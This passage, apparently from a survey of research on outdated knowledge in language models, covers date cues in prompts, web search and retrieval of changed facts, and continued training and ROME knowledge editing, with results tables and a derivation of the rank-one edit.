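$$A_{\text{reform}} - A_{\text{none}} \geq 0.30,$$

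with a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero, before they would call a model's knowledge dependent on the cue. All 19 models that they reached through an API met this standard, with gains of 48 to 100 points. Muse-Glimmer missed it because of the date in its template. Without that date, it gained 61 points.

They also set limits for the controls. A model that doesn't know about the reform shouldn't gain much when a question mentions it, and answers about wards in unchanged provinces shouldn't change. Some models broke both limits. MiniMax-M3, which failed the knowledge test, rose from 0 to 43 percent when the question mentioned the reform, probably because the word "reorganization" led it to guess which neighbor had absorbed the province. When the question gave only a date, MiniMax-M3 and two other models that had shown the same jump stayed between 1 and 8 percent.

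A date gives no such hint, so it is the fairer cue. When Phan and Nguyen substituted it in their criterion after the fact, all but two of the 19 API models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, still gained at least 30 points. Given a date, Opus 4.8 did name only the old province less often, for 10 percent of the wards instead of 92 percent. But 72 percent of its answers gave both names, with the old one first, and the main score counts those as failures.

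Phan and Nguyen added the rest of the study later, including the tests of where to put the date, the date tool, the effect of old and new names in the question, and the count of answers that name both provinces. They label all of it post hoc and treat the results with supplied passages as descriptive. The later tests suggest explanations, and some are large enough to be convincing, but Phan and Nguyen had not committed to them beforehand, and all of them concern one reform in one language.

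### Where the date has to stand

To compare positions, Phan and Nguyen asked about 80 wards without naming a province and counted "old-only" answers, which name only the old province. With a plain system prompt and no date, 78 to 100 percent of each model's answers were old-only. The table shows what happened when the researchers added today's date. "Reasoning" means the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers often let users switch this off.

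| Wording and position of the date | Old-only answers, reasoning off | Old-only answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| "Today is ..." in the system prompt | 68–100% in 10 of 12 models; 31% in Claude Opus 4.7, 19% in Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70–78% in GPT-6 and Kimi-K3; 29–49% in GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| "As of ..." at the start of the question | 10–86% in seven of eight models; 1% in Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% in seven of eight models; 31% in Muse-Glimmer |

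Putting the date in the system prompt, where it usually goes, therefore barely helps most of these models with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on isn't enough to fix this. With reasoning on, at least 70 percent of GPT-6's answers were still old-only when the date was in the system prompt, but none were when it was in the question.

The dated prompts in the table differ in both wording and position, so Phan and Nguyen also tested each wording in the other position, with reasoning off. Moving the "today is" sentence into the question reduced old-only answers in six of the eight models, by 14 to 76 points. Putting "as of" in the system prompt helped only three models and made one worse. So position matters more than wording, at least for these questions. In a larger test with 300 wards and six models, "as of" in the question again worked better than the date in the system prompt in every model,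 by 12 points for Tencent's HY4 to 76 for GPT-6.

Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may set what the model treats as the present, while a date in the question limits what the question is about. This would fit the experiments on OLMo 2, in which a new date in the system prompt changed the year the model stated far more readily than the year its verb tenses implied. A model can therefore state the new year while still using tenses that fit the old one. Nobody has examined the internals of these models to see whether they process dates in the two positions differently.

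The result also depends on how much of the old address the question includes. When the question again named the old province and the system prompt gave the date, nine of the 12 models with reasoning off still gave old-only answers 41 to 99 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 dropped to 1 percent, though it had been among the ten models with at least 68 percent when the question left the province out. Perhaps the name of an abolished province makes the reform easier to recall.

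Muse-Glimmer is an exception. Its chat template has a block with the training cutoff and today's date, and this block strongly affected which provinces the model named. With the block, the model named only the new province for 55 percent of the wards, compared with 9 percent without it. When the block gave a date from before the reform, 99 percent of the answers named only the old province. Meta presumably trained the model with this block, which may be why a date there has such a large effect. Similarly, a version of OLMo 2 whose fine-tuning included a dated system prompt adopted new years far more reliably than a version without one.

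Small differences in these results don't mean much. The 80 wards come from only 24 old provinces, and Phan and Nguyen calculate that a set of that size can detect differences of roughly 20 points or more. Repeating the same run changed overall rates by up to 10 points, and adding a plain system prompt with no date changed a few individual results by as much as 45 points.

### A date tool that models rarely use

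Many chatbots can call tools, small programs that return information such as search results. A developer might offer one that returns the date and expect the model to use it when needed. Phan and Nguyen tried this on six models with reasoning off. Five never called the tool, and the sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29 percent of the questions but still gave the old province every time.

Placing the tool's result in the conversation beforehand did little better, with 69 to 99 percent of answers still old-only. GPT-6-Luna mostly applied the date when it had reasoning switched on and was explicitly told to call the tool, and its old-only answers fell to 29 percent. A model needs both to have the date and to treat it as relevant to a question about an address.

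Another approach is for one model to add the date to the user's question before a second model answers it. All six models then gave fewer answers that named only the old province, but the rewriting model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, inserted the old province as a premise into 7 of the 80 questions. The rewriting also lowered scores by 8 to 12 points on wards whose province had not changed.

Adding even a plain date to a question can turn correct answers into wrong ones. For wards in provinces that the reform had left unchanged, the "as of" cue lowered the accuracy of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 by roughly 20 points, because the models placed some of these wards in neighboring provinces. The cue seems to bias these two models toward answers that reflect a change. An address service that dates every question would need to test places that didn't change as well as places that did.

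### Old names, new names and answers with both

Because Xuyên Mộc district no longer exists, someone could reasonably read a question that mentions it as being about the old map, on which Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu is the right answer. If models read it that way, the temporal default would be partly a sensible interpretation and only partly a failure.

Phan and Nguyen tested this with the wards' new names and no district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85 to 93 percent of their answers. Given an old ward and district without the province, the same two models named only the old province in 85 to 96 percent of answers. Their answers match the map, old or new, that the question's names come from. For these two models, the charitable reading seems right, and adding the word "currently" may be enough to fix the problem. It worked about as well as a date for them and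 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The other models still often gave the old province. Among 120 new ward names that had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek did so for 82 percent, Muse-Glimmer without its template date for 57 percent and Claude Haiku 5.5 for 49 percent. Each name could refer to an old ward or a new one, but nothing in the question pointed to an abolished district.

Claude models often give both the old and new province names. In 70 percent of its answers to undated questions about old addresses, Fable 5.1 gave the old province followed by a note about the change. It got 2 percent under the main score, though 86 percent of its answers mentioned the new province. A person reading such an answer would probably be correctly informed, but a program that keeps the first name it finds would record the old province. Putting the date in the system prompt doesn't reliably prevent this.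 When given the date, Opus 5.5 named both provinces, with the old one first, in 96 percent of its answers to questions that asked about a ward without naming a province.

The scoring is also less certain for these answers than for the rest. The two researchers each labeled 200 answers without seeing the program's label, and agreed with the program on 92 to 93 percent. Most disagreements were over answers that gave both the old and new names. When the program had classed such an answer as putting the old province first, the researchers judged about a third of the time that its final choice was the new one.

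Reasoning made a date in the question very effective, but it did not remove the default when there was no date. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worse with reasoning on, naming only the new province for 9 percent of the wards instead of 51 percent, because many of its answers now gave both names, the old one first.

### When the prompt holds both maps

A developer can also supply the facts themselves. Phan and Nguyen gave 12 models short passages about the places in the questions, some from before the reform and some from after. About half were Wikipedia excerpts. The rest came from templates, because most wards have no article.

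When given only a post-reform passage, the seven small models that didn't know about the reform got 71 to 98 percent of the questions right. Adding a pre-reform passage of the same type raised their share of outdated answers from between 2 and 19 percent to between 14 and 30 percent. Labeling each passage with its date recovered at most 4 points. The five models that knew about the reform gave outdated answers to 0 to 5 percent of the questions when given both passages.

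The small models did much worse when the old passage was a template and the new one a Wikipedia excerpt, giving outdated answers 32 to 62 percent of the time. The templates state the relevant fact more plainly than Wikipedia does, so these models may have been following the clearer passage, whatever its date. The new passage is a template in 79 percent of the full set of questions, so the better results probably overstate how well the models would handle real document collections, which are messier.

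The comparison can't establish that a model's knowledge of a change protects it from being misled by old documents, because the five models with that knowledge also differ from the other seven in size or developer. A larger model may simply be better at weighing two conflicting passages.

### Asking a model to forget

Some researchers want a model to give out-of-date answers. If they test its forecasts on events from 2015, they need it to answer as if it had never read about 2016. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tried to do this by giving models an earlier knowledge cutoff in the prompt. They wrote 675 questions about facts, such as who the US president is with a cutoff in 2022; 303 about the meanings of words, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010; and 689 "counterfactual" questions about events that changed because of something after the cutoff.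 With a cutoff of 2018, for example, the right year for the Tokyo Olympics is 2020, because nobody knew then that a pandemic would delay them to 2021.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) switched to the earlier answer for an average of 82.5 percent of the factual questions and 70.0 percent of the words, but only 19.2 percent of the counterfactual questions. The first two tests were lenient. The factual questions offered two answers, one for each cutoff, so a model that still had the newer fact could pick the other option. A word counted as switched if its definition merely moved closer to the old meaning.

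The gap makes sense if giving a model a date selects among its stored answers without removing any. "Biden" is already stored as an answer for 2022, but getting the Olympics right requires recognizing that the date changed because of the pandemic and then reasoning as though the pandemic had not happened. Reasoning models were much better at this. DeepSeek-R1 answered about 70 percent of the counterfactual questions correctly and OpenAI's o3 about half, compared with roughly 14 percent for DeepSeek-V3. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) later improved on the results of ordinary prompts by adding a recall step, again with the largest gains on counterfactual questions.

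The Vietnamese tests included a version of the same experiment. When told in the system prompt that it was January 1, 2025, every model gave at least 80 percent old-only answers to questions about old addresses. For 12 of the 16 models, this is little evidence that the date mattered, because they gave at least 89 percent old-only answers without any date. But Claude Opus 5.5 had given only 6 percent under the plain prompt, so the earlier date did make it return to the old map.

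### What a date does to unrelated answers

The date in a prompt can affect a model's accuracy on math problems as well as its choice of province. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same questions under every date of 2024, changing only the date in the system prompt. Between a model's best and worst dates, accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 14 on math problems and 7 on programming tasks. None of the multiple-choice questions depended on time. The accuracy of GPT-5.1, whose API adds the date on OpenAI's servers, varied by up to 4 points over one week in December 2025.

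Those differences are between the best and worst dates, and the largest may rest on few questions. Eight of the nine differences on the math test are multiples of 1/132, which suggests that most models answered about 132 problems. Each problem would then be worth about three-quarters of a percentage point. With hundreds of dates tested, the best and worst scores will be far apart even if each date changes only a few answers at random. No date was consistently good or bad. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared two models, or two sets of questions, a given date moved both scores in the same direction 51 percent of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

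Zahran and colleagues give a better idea of the typical effect. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6 percent of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but most of these changes canceled out, and the overall score moved by a median of 2.3 points. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3 percent of answers, about as many as changing how many questions the computer processes at once. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found as much variation from rewording the system prompt as from changing the date, so these models seem sensitive to any small change in the prompt, including the daily change of date.

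This noise is much too small to explain the effect of a date on answers to questions about Vietnam. Comparing dated and undated prompts is still complicated, however, because a provider may add a date that the researcher can't see. Phan and Nguyen checked one reseller of API access for this and found that GPT-5.5 gave the current date correctly in all seven trials, although their prompts had not supplied it. The model therefore had the date even when answering "undated" prompts, and it still named only the old provinces.

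## Retrieval: looking up the current referent

A date in the prompt can only help a model choose among answers it has already learned. If a fact changed after the training cutoff, the model has to get the new answer from an outside source, usually a web search.

Suppose a model's training data end in December 2025, and a year later, when Andy Burnham is prime minister, someone asks it what the British prime minister has said about rail fares. If the model decides not to search, it will probably answer about Keir Starmer. If it does search, the results depend on its query. "Keir Starmer rail fares" would bring up genuine pages that never mention Burnham, while "prime minister rail fares December 2026" is more likely to find pages about him. The search engine then ranks the matching pages, and may put a widely linked article from 2025 above a short report from last week. The system also has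 to work out how old each page is, which is hard when pages have no date or sites put new dates on old text. Finally, the model has to reconcile the pages with what it learned in training, that Starmer is prime minister, and if every page is about Starmer, nothing in the prompt contradicts this.

### The decision to search

Many assistants let the model decide whether to search and guide it in the system prompt. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) prints a prompt that its researchers extracted from GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model. The prompt lists three main reasons to search: the information changes often, as prices and policies do; the user is making a costly decision; or the fact is obscure enough that the model may get it wrong. It also instructs the model to search whenever it would otherwise refuse to answer because its knowledge might be out of date.

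That last rule works only if the model has low confidence in its answer. Elbadry and colleagues found that a model can give an outdated name with high confidence. It then has no reason to refuse, and so no reason to search. The prime minister's name isn't obscure either, so none of these rules applies unless the model classifies the office as something that changes.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* measured how often commercial products searched when searching was optional. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each of three products searched. A "time word" is a year or a word such as "November" or "recent".

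| Product | General questions | All news questions | News questions with a time word | News questions without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 92 | 98 | 82 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1 | 90 | 99 | 77 |
| Mistral Small | 0 | 20 | 34 | 2 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok each skipped the search and answered wrongly on only two of the 200 news questions. Mistral Small skipped the search on 152. On 90 of those, it chose "not enough information", although a search could have supplied the information. It got 42 of the other 62 right and 20 wrong.

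The comparison between products isn't quite fair. The researchers meant to tell every model to search only for current information or obscure facts it didn't know, but GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of a bug in their code. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but couldn't reliably tell when those two had searched.

All the news questions were about events the models had probably never read about. A changed fact is harder because the model has already learned an answer, and a question such as "Who chairs the BBC?" usually contains no time word. The last column is therefore the best guide to changed facts, though even those rates may be too high.

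Searching every time would avoid the problem, but it takes time, costs money and causes errors of its own. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones. "Who runs the business and energy department?" has no answer, since Britain abolished that department in 2023. A search could easily turn up the head of one of its successors and lead the model to give that name.

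Researchers have looked for better rules for when to search. *How often do Answers Change* (2026) classifies questions by how often their answers are likely to change, so that a system could search for the prime minister's name but not for the boiling point of water. *AdaSearch* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good choices, to teach a model when to rely on memory and when to search. The drift probe could also trigger a search, at least in models whose internal activity a developer can read.

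### Joining the histories of two names

When a model searches, it needs the right name for the query, and it can get this wrong when a name has passed from one company to another. For example, SBC Communications bought AT&T Corporation in 2005 and took over its name. If a user asks who ran AT&T in 2003, a search for "AT&T chief executive 2003" finds David Dorman, who headed AT&T Corporation. But the company that is now AT&T was then SBC, and its chief executive was Edward Whitacre. The user could mean either company, so a good answer names both executives and explains why there are two.

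A search for "SBC Communications" finds many pages from before the takeover and very little about what the company has done since. To describe how the company's workforce has changed since 2003, a system would have to join SBC's figures up to 2005 to AT&T's figures after that, and leave out figures from the older AT&T even though they appear under the right name.

Name changes made old newspapers hard to search long before chatbots existed. A search for "Accenture" misses articles from the 1990s, when the firm was called Andersen Consulting. Holzmann, Tahmasebi and Risse (2017), in *Named Entity Evolution Recognition on the Blogosphere*, describe a program that finds such name changes using the texts themselves. It looks at periods when a name is likely to have changed, collects the terms that most often appear near the name in documents from those periods, and identifies which of them are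 other names for the same thing. One clue is a shared word, such as "Obama" in "Senator Obama" and "President Obama". A search engine can then add the other names to a user's query.

An earlier version of the program worked on newspapers, but blogs produced many false matches, including rival products, neighboring countries and predecessors in office. Holzmann and colleagues filtered these with DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. For example, "Vatican" often appears near "Pope Benedict XVI", but DBpedia shows that the Vatican isn't a person, so it can't be another name for the pope. That check alone won't remove a predecessor, because Starmer and Burnham are both people. The researchers cared more about avoiding false matches than finding every true one, because a wrong name adds irrelevant pages to the search, while a missing one leaves it no worse than before.

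Today a system can often look up names instead of discovering them. It needs a table that gives the dates for each name, such as this one for the two telephone companies.

| Company | Name | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | SBC | 1995 | November 2005 |
| X | AT&T | November 2005 | Present |
| Y | AT&T | Before 1995 | November 2005 |

If a row records that entity $e$ had the name $n$ from date $b$ until date $f$, the entities that a name could refer to at time $t$ are

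$$E(n, t) = \{\,e : \text{a row } (e, n, b, f) \text{ has } b \le t < f\,\}.$$

Looking up "AT&T" in the table gives Y for 2003 and X for 2026. Once the system has settled on X, it can use the table in reverse to find all of X's names, then search for "SBC" in documents from before the takeover and "AT&T" in later ones. The table can show that a question about "AT&T in 2003" is ambiguous, but not whether it means the company that had the name then or the one that has it now.

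Wikidata is a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. Its editors can attach start and end dates to an entity's official name, but not to the names in the entity's "also known as" list. A program that uses only that list can't tell a current name from an old one.

For a split or a merger, the system needs a different kind of record, one that shows which body replaced which and when, like the official table that Phan and Nguyen used for Vietnam's wards. Holzmann and colleagues noted that DBpedia had no entry linking Czechoslovakia to the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and wanted their program to find such links. Adding the successors' names to a search is useful because pages about them often discuss the old country. But the system should not treat those names as aliases when it answers, since neither successor is Czechoslovakia.

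### Ranking pages by age

Even a query with the right name brings up old pages. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built a large test of how these pages affect language models' answers. They compared monthly versions of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and used a program to pick out sentences in which a fact had changed. A language model then turned each change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one, producing 96,124 questions. The researchers also built a small search engine that covers both old and current versions of the articles.

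When the engine ranked documents only by how well their words matched the question, 87 percent of searches returned a document with the current answer in the top five results, and 88 percent returned one with the outdated answer. Similar rates are expected because the two versions of an article are nearly identical.

Ouyang and colleagues then made the engine favor recent documents with a Gaussian decay. Such a penalty typically has the form

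$$\text{score}(d) = \text{match}(q, d) \times \exp\left(-\frac{\text{age}(d)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\text{match}(q, d)$ measures how well the document $d$ fits the query $q$, and σ sets how quickly a document loses its value. Outdated documents now appeared in the top five for 50 percent of searches, but current ones appeared for only 70 percent. A penalty for age also pushes down old pages that are still right, so a search engine can't remove outdated answers this way without losing some good ones. The model has to sort out the rest.

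### Old and new versions in one prompt

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well models do that by giving them four passages directly. One had the current answer, and the other three were on the same subject but didn't help. The researchers then replaced one of the unhelpful passages with one that had the outdated answer. In the prompt, they included today's date and the date each passage was last modified, and they told the model to prefer the most current information. The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers. In the remaining cases, the model said it didn't know.

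| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 81 | 5 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 69 | 5 | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76 | 54 | 4 | 20 |

The order of the passages also mattered. Given one current and one outdated passage, the largest Llama was right 90 percent of the time if the current one came first and 75 percent if it came last. Qwen did better with the current passage last, at 70 percent compared with 42 percent when it came first. A developer therefore can't fix the problem for every model by sorting the results by date.

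Ouyang and colleagues also asked the models whether each passage was current. The largest Llama answered incorrectly 4 percent of the time when it judged both passages correctly, and 36 percent of the time when it recognized the old passage as outdated but didn't accept the new one as current.

These models date from 2024, and the old passages were earlier versions of the same article, whereas outdated web pages come from many sites and differ in wording and detail. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on real web pages in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. They asked each model 144 questions about fast-changing facts and gave it a fixed set of pages, with search turned off. The sets were roughly similar in length, except for the one with only the pages needed to answer. The table gives GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy.

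| Misleading pages in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8 |
| Outdated pages | 64.6 |
| Outdated pages, and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6 |
| Both of these and falsified pages, with web addresses visible | 43.1 |
| The same pages, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 |

Outdated pages alone caused the model to miss nine of 144 questions. Ouyang and colleagues found a larger loss in older models, although the two studies differ too much for a close comparison. The loss may be smaller here partly because always choosing the newest page works in such a test. That strategy fails when a newer page answers a different question. For example, one question is who has won the most Album of the Year awards. A page from before February 2024 names two people tied at four wins, which is out of date. A page from 2026 names Taylor Swift, but only as the artist with the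 most awards, so it doesn't answer the question, which isn't limited to artists.

Some of the falsified pages were old text with a new date. Others were copies of the correct page with a name changed. To find out what models rely on, Hu and colleagues swapped the pages' labels without changing their text. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the web addresses of correct and falsified pages lowered it by 23.6. Models evidently rely heavily on a page's date and source, so getting the date wrong can make the answer wrong.

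Having a model judge every page before answering raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on the set with falsified pages and visible addresses from 43.1 to 57.6 percent, but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's from 34.8 to 19.8 percent.

An outdated document can also override a correct answer from the model's memory, which is the subject of *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026).

### Search agents that slip into the past

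A search agent is a model that runs several searches in a row, using the results of each to write the next. It can lose track of the present along the way. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on RT-QA, a benchmark of 320 Chinese questions whose answers may change from day to day. Each question comes with a program that extracts the current answer from the relevant website at the time of the test. One question is whether there are any performances tomorrow at China's National Centre for the Performing Arts. On October 31, 2025, the right answer was no, and a day later it was a list of three performances.

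From January 10 to 15, 2026, eight models answered the questions with the same search tools and the current time in the system prompt. Overall accuracy ranged from 30.7 percent for Qwen3-235B to 46.5 percent for Doubao-Seed-1.8, and GPT-5.2 scored 41.0 percent.

Some questions identify a place by a past event. One asked the agent to find the city where something called the Spring Institute opened on October 28, 2025, and then list the exhibitions starting "this month" at that city's museum. The agent correctly identified the city as Shenzhen, but it searched for exhibitions starting in October 2025 instead of the current month, January 2026. Zhou and colleagues call this temporal confusion. It resembles Phan and Nguyen's finding that a date near the question affects the answer more than a date in the system prompt, because the past date here was in the question and the search results.

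Averaged over the eight models, accuracy was 41 percent on questions that name the place, 37 percent on those with one intermediate step and 42 percent on those with more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that accuracy recovers because a longer chain forces an agent to plan and so to keep the dates separate. But the last group has only 59 questions, and a simpler explanation may be that some of them had easier final answers.

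The researchers' own check is inconclusive. On January 20 they added a warning to prioritize the current date over any date found in a search. Accuracy on the one-step questions was 40.4 percent, and they take the rise from 33.0 percent on January 10 as support. But accuracy had already reached 40.2 percent on January 15 without the warning. The one-step questions overtook the harder ones mainly because accuracy on the harder ones fell from 44.1 to 37.3 percent.

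A second experiment changed only the system prompt for Qwen3-235B. Stressing that the task needed live information, and then requiring the model to turn words like "yesterday" into dates, raised accuracy from 16.0 to 28.2 percent. Telling it to keep past dates from search results separate from the current date added another 2.4 points, a small gain given that the model's score moved by as much as 8.9 points from one day to the next.

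The museum example shows that the error is real, but it isn't the main reason agents fail. Zhou and colleagues classified more than 7,000 failed attempts and attributed 20 percent to problems with time. That figure also includes agents that searched for an exact date and missed a page that said "today" or "yesterday". Another 20 percent failed because the agent read only the extracts in the search results, and 15 percent because it opened the page but read only part of it.

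### Has search made cutoffs unimportant?

The best evidence that retrieval has solved the problem of outdated referents comes from tests on recent news, such as LiveNewsBench and the audit by Stanford HAI, in which the best models with search answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. If a chatbot can look up this morning's news, it hardly seems to matter when its training data end.

Both tests use questions that suit search. The BBC is easy for search engines to find, so *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper behind the Stanford audit, describes its results as a best case. The chatbots also chose from a list of answers, and their accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when they had to write their own. They averaged 79.3 percent on Hindi news, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other regions.

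Most of the errors in the audit came from the search. In 39 percent of the 1,497 wrong answers, the chatbot didn't find a relevant page, and in 33 percent it answered from a page on the same subject that had different facts. One chatbot, asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, found an English trade site and answered 10 percent, but the figure in the BBC's article was 7 percent.

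Chatbots did much worse when a question contained a small falsehood, such as a statement credited to the wrong person. GPT-5 answered 19 percent of these questions correctly, and Grok 4 answered 70 percent. A question about what "Chancellor Scholz" announced today contains the same sort of mistake, and people whose knowledge is out of date will ask such questions. The audit didn't test outdated names separately, so chatbots may handle them better or worse than invented details.

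How well a chatbot handles fresh news is also weak evidence of how well it handles replaced facts, because a new event has no older answer to compete with. Tech.co's *Study* describes a BBC test from early 2025 in which chatbots named Rishi Sunak as prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister, although both had left office. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, and the chatbots still sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Such errors could come from a skipped search or from an old page among the results.

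*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests models on 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, in fields such as drug approvals, finance and sport. It counts outdated answers separately from other errors. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly, presumably by inferring the answers from older information. A correct answer about a changed fact therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot looked it up.

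Hu and colleagues also ran their 144 questions with live search. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7 | 40.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3 | 17.4 |

GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 22 points without search and by 21 with it. If search made a model's own knowledge unimportant, the gap should have shrunk more. The lead doesn't necessarily come from a later training cutoff, because the models also differ in ability and in the search tools they use.

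To find the cause of each failure by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Hu and colleagues reran the model with only the pages it needed, and then with those pages plus everything else the search had found. In the most common case, the model succeeded the first time and failed the second, which meant the extra pages had misled it. In the Stanford audit, by contrast, chatbots nearly always answered correctly once they had the right page. The difference is probably due to the questions. Few pages give conflicting accounts of a detail from this morning's news, but a record or an office that keeps changing leaves behind many pages that were once correct.

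The claim is therefore close to true for prominent news but much weaker for facts that have replaced older ones. A later cutoff can still help with these replaced facts, because a model that has learned of a change can put the new name in its query and recognize that an old page is outdated. The best evidence comes from Vietnam's reform, where old passages rarely misled models that had already learned about it. But a fair test would need two versions of one model with different cutoffs and the same search tool.

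## Changing the weights: continued training and knowledge editing

Search works better when a model's weights already contain information about a change, so developers have a reason to put new facts into the weights as well as the prompt. Training a model from scratch does this most thoroughly but costs the most. Continued training costs less because it starts from an existing model's weights and trains them on newer text. Knowledge editing costs even less because it makes only a small, targeted change to the weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question.

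### Training on newer text

Continued training works like the original training, except that the model learns to predict only the new text. It uses the same weights to predict the old text, so each update can make older knowledge harder to recall, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old text back in.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TiC-LM*, using web pages that Common Crawl collected in 114 months from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model heavily on the first month and then updated it once for each later month, in order. With replay, a share $\alpha_t$ of the training tokens in month $t$ comes from the newest crawl, and the rest is divided equally among the earlier ones. Setting $\alpha_t = 1/t$ gives every month the same weight, so by the hundredth month only 1 percent of the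 text is new, while $\alpha_t = 1/2$ reserves half for the newest month.

The table compares each method with a single model trained from scratch on all 114 months. The figures are differences in log-perplexity, so lower is better, and 0.082 means perplexity is about 8.5 percent higher.

| Method | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Replay, equal shares for all months | 0.001 | 0.044 |
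| Replay, half new text | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Replay, half new text, with smaller updates in later years | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

The best version of replay roughly matched regular retraining on older months and beat it on current ones, with 2.6 times less computation. That saving assumes a developer wants a new model every two years, because it counts the computation used to train seven models. The last of the seven used only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continually trained model, so a developer who needs just one up-to-date model would do better to train it once.

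Replay can also make predictions worse in fields that change quickly. It worsened predictions of the documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, because much of the replayed text is older than PyTorch. It improved them for NumPy, a library that dates from 1995. On Wikipedia passages where facts had changed, replay made little difference. The models often predicted a month's changes best after training on crawls from years later, probably because people keep writing about an event long after it happens.

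Li and colleagues measured only perplexity on the tests that track changes over time, because accuracy was too noisy with training runs of this size. They also measured accuracy on 22 general tasks, but those aren't designed to depend on dates, so the results don't show which prime minister the models would name. Replay could make outdated answers more likely, because it trains the model again on old articles that call Rishi Sunak the current prime minister.

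### How ROME changes one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single matrix in one of the model's MLPs, the small networks that process each token's vector separately. This matrix, $W$, multiplies a vector $k$, and the layer adds the result, $Wk$, to the token's vector. ROME treats the matrix as a memory in which $k$ is a key and $Wk$ is the value stored under it.

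Suppose a developer wants a model to complete "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Andy Burnham" instead of "Keir Starmer". The key, $k_*$, is the input vector to $W$ at "Kingdom", the last token of the subject. Edits worked best at that position and in the middle layers.

ROME first computes a new value, $v_*$. With all the weights fixed, it adjusts $W$'s output vector at "Kingdom" until the model continues with "Andy Burnham". It does this with various random passages in front of the sentence, so that the value works in more than one context.

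Next it has to change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$. Many matrices would do that, so ROME chooses the one that least disturbs a large sample of other keys, $k_1, \dots, k_P$, from ordinary text:

$$\min_{\hat W} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \lVert \hat W k_i - W k_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

Let $\Delta = \hat W - W$ be the change, $r = v_* - W k_*$ the difference between the new value and the old one, and $C = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$ a summary of the sampled keys. The sum then equals $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top)$, and the constraint becomes $\Delta k_* = r$. With a vector $\lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for minimizing under a constraint, the condition for a minimum is

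$$\Delta C = \lambda k_*^\top, \quad \text{so} \quad \Delta = \lambda k_*^\top C^{-1}.$$

Multiplying by $k_*$ and using the constraint gives $\lambda = r / (k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*)$, and therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

This is a column vector times a row vector, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. The formula also gives the side effect on any other key $k$:

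$$\Delta k = r \cdot \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with it. For example, if $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_* = (1, 0)$, the key $(0, 1)$ keeps its old value and $(0.6, 0.8)$ receives 60 percent of the change. In a real model, $C^{-1}$ also reduces the change along directions that are common in ordinary text.

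Protecting the other keys makes a large difference. When the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning to put new answers into the model GPT-J, it learned all of them but got nearly 90 percent of questions about neighboring facts wrong. To protect the other keys, however, a developer must first collect statistics about the keys, once for each model. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for an 8-billion-parameter model at about 56 hours on one A100 processor.

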